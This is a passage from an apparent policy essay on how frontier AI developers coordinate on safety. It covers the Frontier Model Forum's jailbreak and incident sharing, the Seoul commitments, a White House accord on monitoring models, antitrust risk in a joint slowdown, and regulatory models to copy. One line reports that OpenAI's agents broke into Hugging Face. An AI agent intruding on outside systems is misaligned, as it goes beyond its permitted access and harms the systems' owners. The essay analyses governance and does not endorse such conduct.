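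| A state ready to bind the rest | Yes, through a treaty | Only for federally funded purchases | No, but it paid half the cost | Partly for openness, not yet for speed |

A few cases chosen because they look like successes can't prove that these conditions are necessary. The HFC case is useful because it met two of the conditions, a substitute and a small number of producers, and the companies still had to wait for Congress to supply the third.

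AI developers come closest to DuPont's position on practices such as outside testing, which they can adopt while selling the same products. A long slowdown is different because DuPont hoped to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs, while no developer has a safer product that customers would buy at a higher price instead of a more capable model. If safety research produced one, its maker would have a commercial reason to support strict rules. Competitors might then distrust its motives, as European producers did when they suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

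Governments could also count CFCs by the ton, so they could begin with a modest cut and deepen it later. A cap on AI chips could also start modestly, but it would weaken as training methods improved.

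## How AI's coalitions compare with those institutions

By December 2026 the leading American AI developers had one joint safety body and plans for a second. They had also signed several sets of promises in front of governments. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in all of these arrangements. None of them lets anyone fine a company or stop it from training a model.

### The Frontier Model Forum

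Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The entry criteria in the Forum's *Membership* are fairly demanding. An applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews could delay a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years. But the criteria, much like those of the DNA companies' consortium, cover only entry and include no later inspections or penalties.

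The Forum's most substantial work is an agreement to share information, which its members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are repeatable tricks for getting around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model
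- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons and models' ability to act on their own

A member of the Frontier Model Forum that finds a jailbreak can warn its rivals, who may use the warning only for safety and security. Members have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026. The Forum planned to try sharing with other developers, but in May its six members were still sharing only with one another.

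The Forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements but gives no examples. INPO keeps its inspections secret too, but outsiders can at least count how often reactors shut down. Nobody outside the Forum can tell whether OpenAI used the exchange to warn other members after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Forum also argues that sharing information with competitors should not trigger a duty to report it to the government, because companies would then share less. The concern is reasonable, but nuclear operators must report many events to their regulator and still discuss the lessons through INPO.

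Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 10 issue briefs and 5 technical reports published between January 2025 and July 2026. Most deal with testing and safeguards. One concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's, so that work protects members' business as well as the public. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a newer project, which scores a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do, how wide a range it covers, and how easy it is to find and use. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21 and will check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores.

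### What became of the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had a wider membership. Samsung, IBM and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the original 16 signatories, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below its own thresholds.

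In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All were among the 20 signatories, so 60 percent of signatories had kept the easier promise, to publish a framework. Samsung, IBM, Zhipu and the French developer Mistral were among the eight that had not. Williams and Freund still counted 12 a year later.

The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks within about a week of the Paris summit. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. The harder promise was to pause, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to do so. That is difficult to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, but the Seoul commitments contain no penalty for it.

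### The White House accord

Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control they accepted:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
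2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reported that the accord mentions no consequences for a breach and doesn't stop companies from choosing their own evaluators or keeping the findings private.

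The signatories and the administration disagreed about what the accord had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The original text had no deadlines. The White House published some on December 3, after the companies met a federal task force led by the Director of National Intelligence. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards and "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also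 internal, so the six companies could all meet the January deadline with different standards.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, so the other four have more to do by the December deadline. Meta is the most interesting case because Zuckerberg had wanted to leave safety to each company.

### The employees' letter

Two months before the accord, employees of frontier developers had made a more ambitious request in an open letter, asking the US for a way to pace AI. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

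*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. One such tool might let one country verify that a data center in another has stopped training. The signers thought the tools were necessary because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

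People signed as individuals, as at the Emerys' search conferences, so they couldn't commit their employers. Meta's chief scientist signed, for example, but Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That can matter in a race because an executive who privately wants to slow down may not know that rivals do too. Schulman also hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

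### What rivals may agree on

Companies that followed Schulman's suggestion would run into antitrust law. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18 over an alleged agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs say the chief executives agreed publicly when three of them endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They cite the employees' letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that a joint slowdown would give subscribers less for their money.

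A court would probably work through such a case in roughly this order:

1. It looks for an agreement. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that slows down alone has agreed with nobody. Similar behavior by competitors isn't enough either, because they may all be reacting to the same accident.
2. It asks what the companies agreed on. Agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output are usually illegal whatever the reason. For shared technical standards and joint research, courts normally weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.
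3. It considers the companies' justification. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

A joint limit on speed is riskier than a shared safety standard because it removes a way of competing. Suppose developers agree that every new model must pass the same test for dangerous behavior. A company with better safety research might pass in three weeks instead of six and release its model first. If developers instead agree to wait six months before releasing new models, that company can't use its better research to release first.

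| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to delay a model | Very low |
| Ask Congress together for a limit that binds everyone | Low, since the law generally protects joint lobbying |
| Warn one another about jailbreaks | Low, if they don't discuss prices or release plans |
| Adopt a common safety test | Moderate, and higher if it shuts out newcomers |
| Promise one another not to release a model until it passes | Higher |
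| Agree on how fast capabilities may grow | Highest |

Agreements between competitors can hurt the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of using a joint research program on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment that would reduce it. The department alleged that they had agreed, among other things, not to install new devices before a common date. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

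In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks among AI companies "or at least enable" them. Within a week, Loupia (2026) reported in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that competition specialists feared a collective slowdown would amount to an illegal agreement. After the essay, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also called it a ruse, although they favor safety talks with a better structure.

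The suspicion has some basis, because a leading company would lose its place by stopping alone but keep its whole lead if everyone stopped together. Its safety concerns may still be sincere, but officials have to judge an agreement by who gains from its terms rather than by the companies' reasons for wanting it.

The Defense Production Act may offer a narrower route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. They would also have to approve and supervise an AI agreement, so the companies could not set its terms alone.

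### Who is missing

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or signed the accord. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies made their own safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, but these don't connect them with American developers. In the summer and fall of 2026, the American and Chinese governments did more to link the two industries than the companies did.

The American bodies are also missing some major companies. Nvidia and xAI are outside the Forum, and Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the world's computing power, did not sign the accord. Either pair could weaken a slowdown that the other companies agreed to.

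Many leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from companies outside both bodies, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. These developers could test a model before release, as the accord requires, but they can't monitor it on other people's computers afterwards or withdraw it. An institution that included them would have to focus on the period before release.

AI's coalitions don't include customers, insurers or the general public. The absence of insurers matters particularly, because the reactor operators' joint insurer makes INPO's ratings expensive to ignore. AI developers don't need catastrophe insurance to operate, so no insurer can demand safety from all of them. Some members of the public have organized outside the industry. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to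 slow AI down. The campaign can pressure politicians, but it has no part in setting the companies' standards.

In Britain, the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts conferences on British and American affairs, drafted ten principles for responsible AI development after King Charles III invited AI companies to a meeting in Scotland. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed them by early December (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). A neutral convener is one of Gray's conditions for collaboration, and the foundation may be more neutral than the White House, which also buys and regulates AI.

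The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has technical knowledge that a charity lacks. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help the industry develop practices that could later become formal standards, though the institute does not intend to make them compulsory.

### Should the industry police itself?

Dave Karpf disagreed when Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. He replied that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with large fines.

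Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator works alongside Anthropic's employees and has the same skills but earns a fifth of that, Karpf expects the evaluator to apply for a job there eventually. If Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators well, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

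AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, proposes safeguards against this. Evaluators would control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions address the Enron problem fairly directly, since Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. They don't settle who should pay the evaluators' salaries, but a common fund might help. If the accord's six signatories each paid $10 million a year into one, it could employ 150 evaluators at $400,000 each, and no single company could cut off their pay.

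Someone would still have to check the evaluators, a problem Desai (2026) raises about the accord's auditors in *Schellman CEO*. She runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would gain from a rule that favored accredited firms, but the problem is real. After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect the accountants who audit listed companies, but the accord has no equivalent.

Others are more comfortable with self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. Amodei is closer to Karpf's position than Karpf's essay suggests, because he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

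Karpf is probably right about enforcement. The chemical industry's program didn't expel anyone, and even INPO needed the regulator at Peach Bottom. But he underrates what evaluators can do by informing people, as METR did when it published its doubts about Anthropic's warning threshold. METR could not make Anthropic act on those doubts, though, and it works there because Anthropic invited it.

### Models to copy

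In July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the government's role in it. By September their companies were working on a body of their own. The effort began with Hassabis's proposal to imitate the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that oversees American brokers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (AFP, 2026).

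Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to call their group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they now intend to start without that oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

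The new authority would lack the legal backing that gives FINRA its power. American law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of its rules. A broker therefore can't simply carry on after FINRA expels it, as a developer could after leaving the new authority.

Nobody seems to have proposed an exact copy of INPO, though the Frontier Model Forum names nuclear energy and aviation as industries with useful lessons. Bank supervision has more advocates, including Amodei. Each model depends on something that AI lacks:

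| Model | What makes it work | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Compulsory membership, with a public agency reviewing its rules | A law that makes developers join, and an agency able to reject rules that favor the founders |
| INPO | Strict inspections by peers, a shared insurer, and a regulator that can close a plant | A license or insurance that depends on the inspection, and inspectors who don't work for a rival |
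| Bank supervision | Government examiners with a legal right to see a bank's records | A law granting the same access, and enough officials who understand frontier models |

Bank supervisors can also limit a company's growth. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve forbade Wells Fargo to grow until it had fixed its management failures. The limit lasted more than seven years and raised no antitrust problem because it didn't require an agreement among banks. A similar power over AI could hold back one careless developer without slowing the others.

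But access and legal powers don't guarantee that supervisors will act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. They had known about many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't pressed it hard enough to fix them. A supervisor of AI developers would have even less time to act if capabilities grow as quickly as Amodei expects.

### Bargains or institutions

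Measured against the checklist drawn from Emery, Trist and their successors, the existing arrangements look mostly like bargains among rivals:

| Requirement | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of member | Developers and cloud companies | Developers and a chip designer, with a federal task force | Companies from several countries, with governments as hosts |
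| Aims that decide who belongs | Yes, at entry | Only in general terms | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| No dominant member or funder | Six large companies share the cost | Depends on the president's interest | Depends on host governments |
| Real authority | Only over how members use shared information | None | None |
| Its own source of information | Yes, from members | Only what companies and their auditors pass on | None beyond what companies publish |
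| A way to revise rules in time | Public comment on some documents | Regular meetings | Occasional summits |

The Forum comes closest to doing one job of a referent organization, because it collects warnings that no member could gather alone. The accord's membership is closer to that of a matrix, because Nvidia and the government have different roles from the developers. However, Nvidia's chief executive has opposed a coordinated slowdown, and the president wants American companies to stay ahead. Emery and Trist would probably have seen the accord as an accommodation, because the companies avoid new regulation for now and the administration can point to their promises.

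A bargain can sometimes be the right tool. The speed of the race comes mostly from rivalry among a few companies, so an agreement among them could slow it for a while, at least until Chinese developers caught up. But that agreement would also carry the greatest antitrust risk. The companies are much freer to cooperate on security weaknesses and accidents. The effects of these spread far beyond the industry, so the companies also need the customers, insurers and open-weight developers who don't yet belong to their coalitions.
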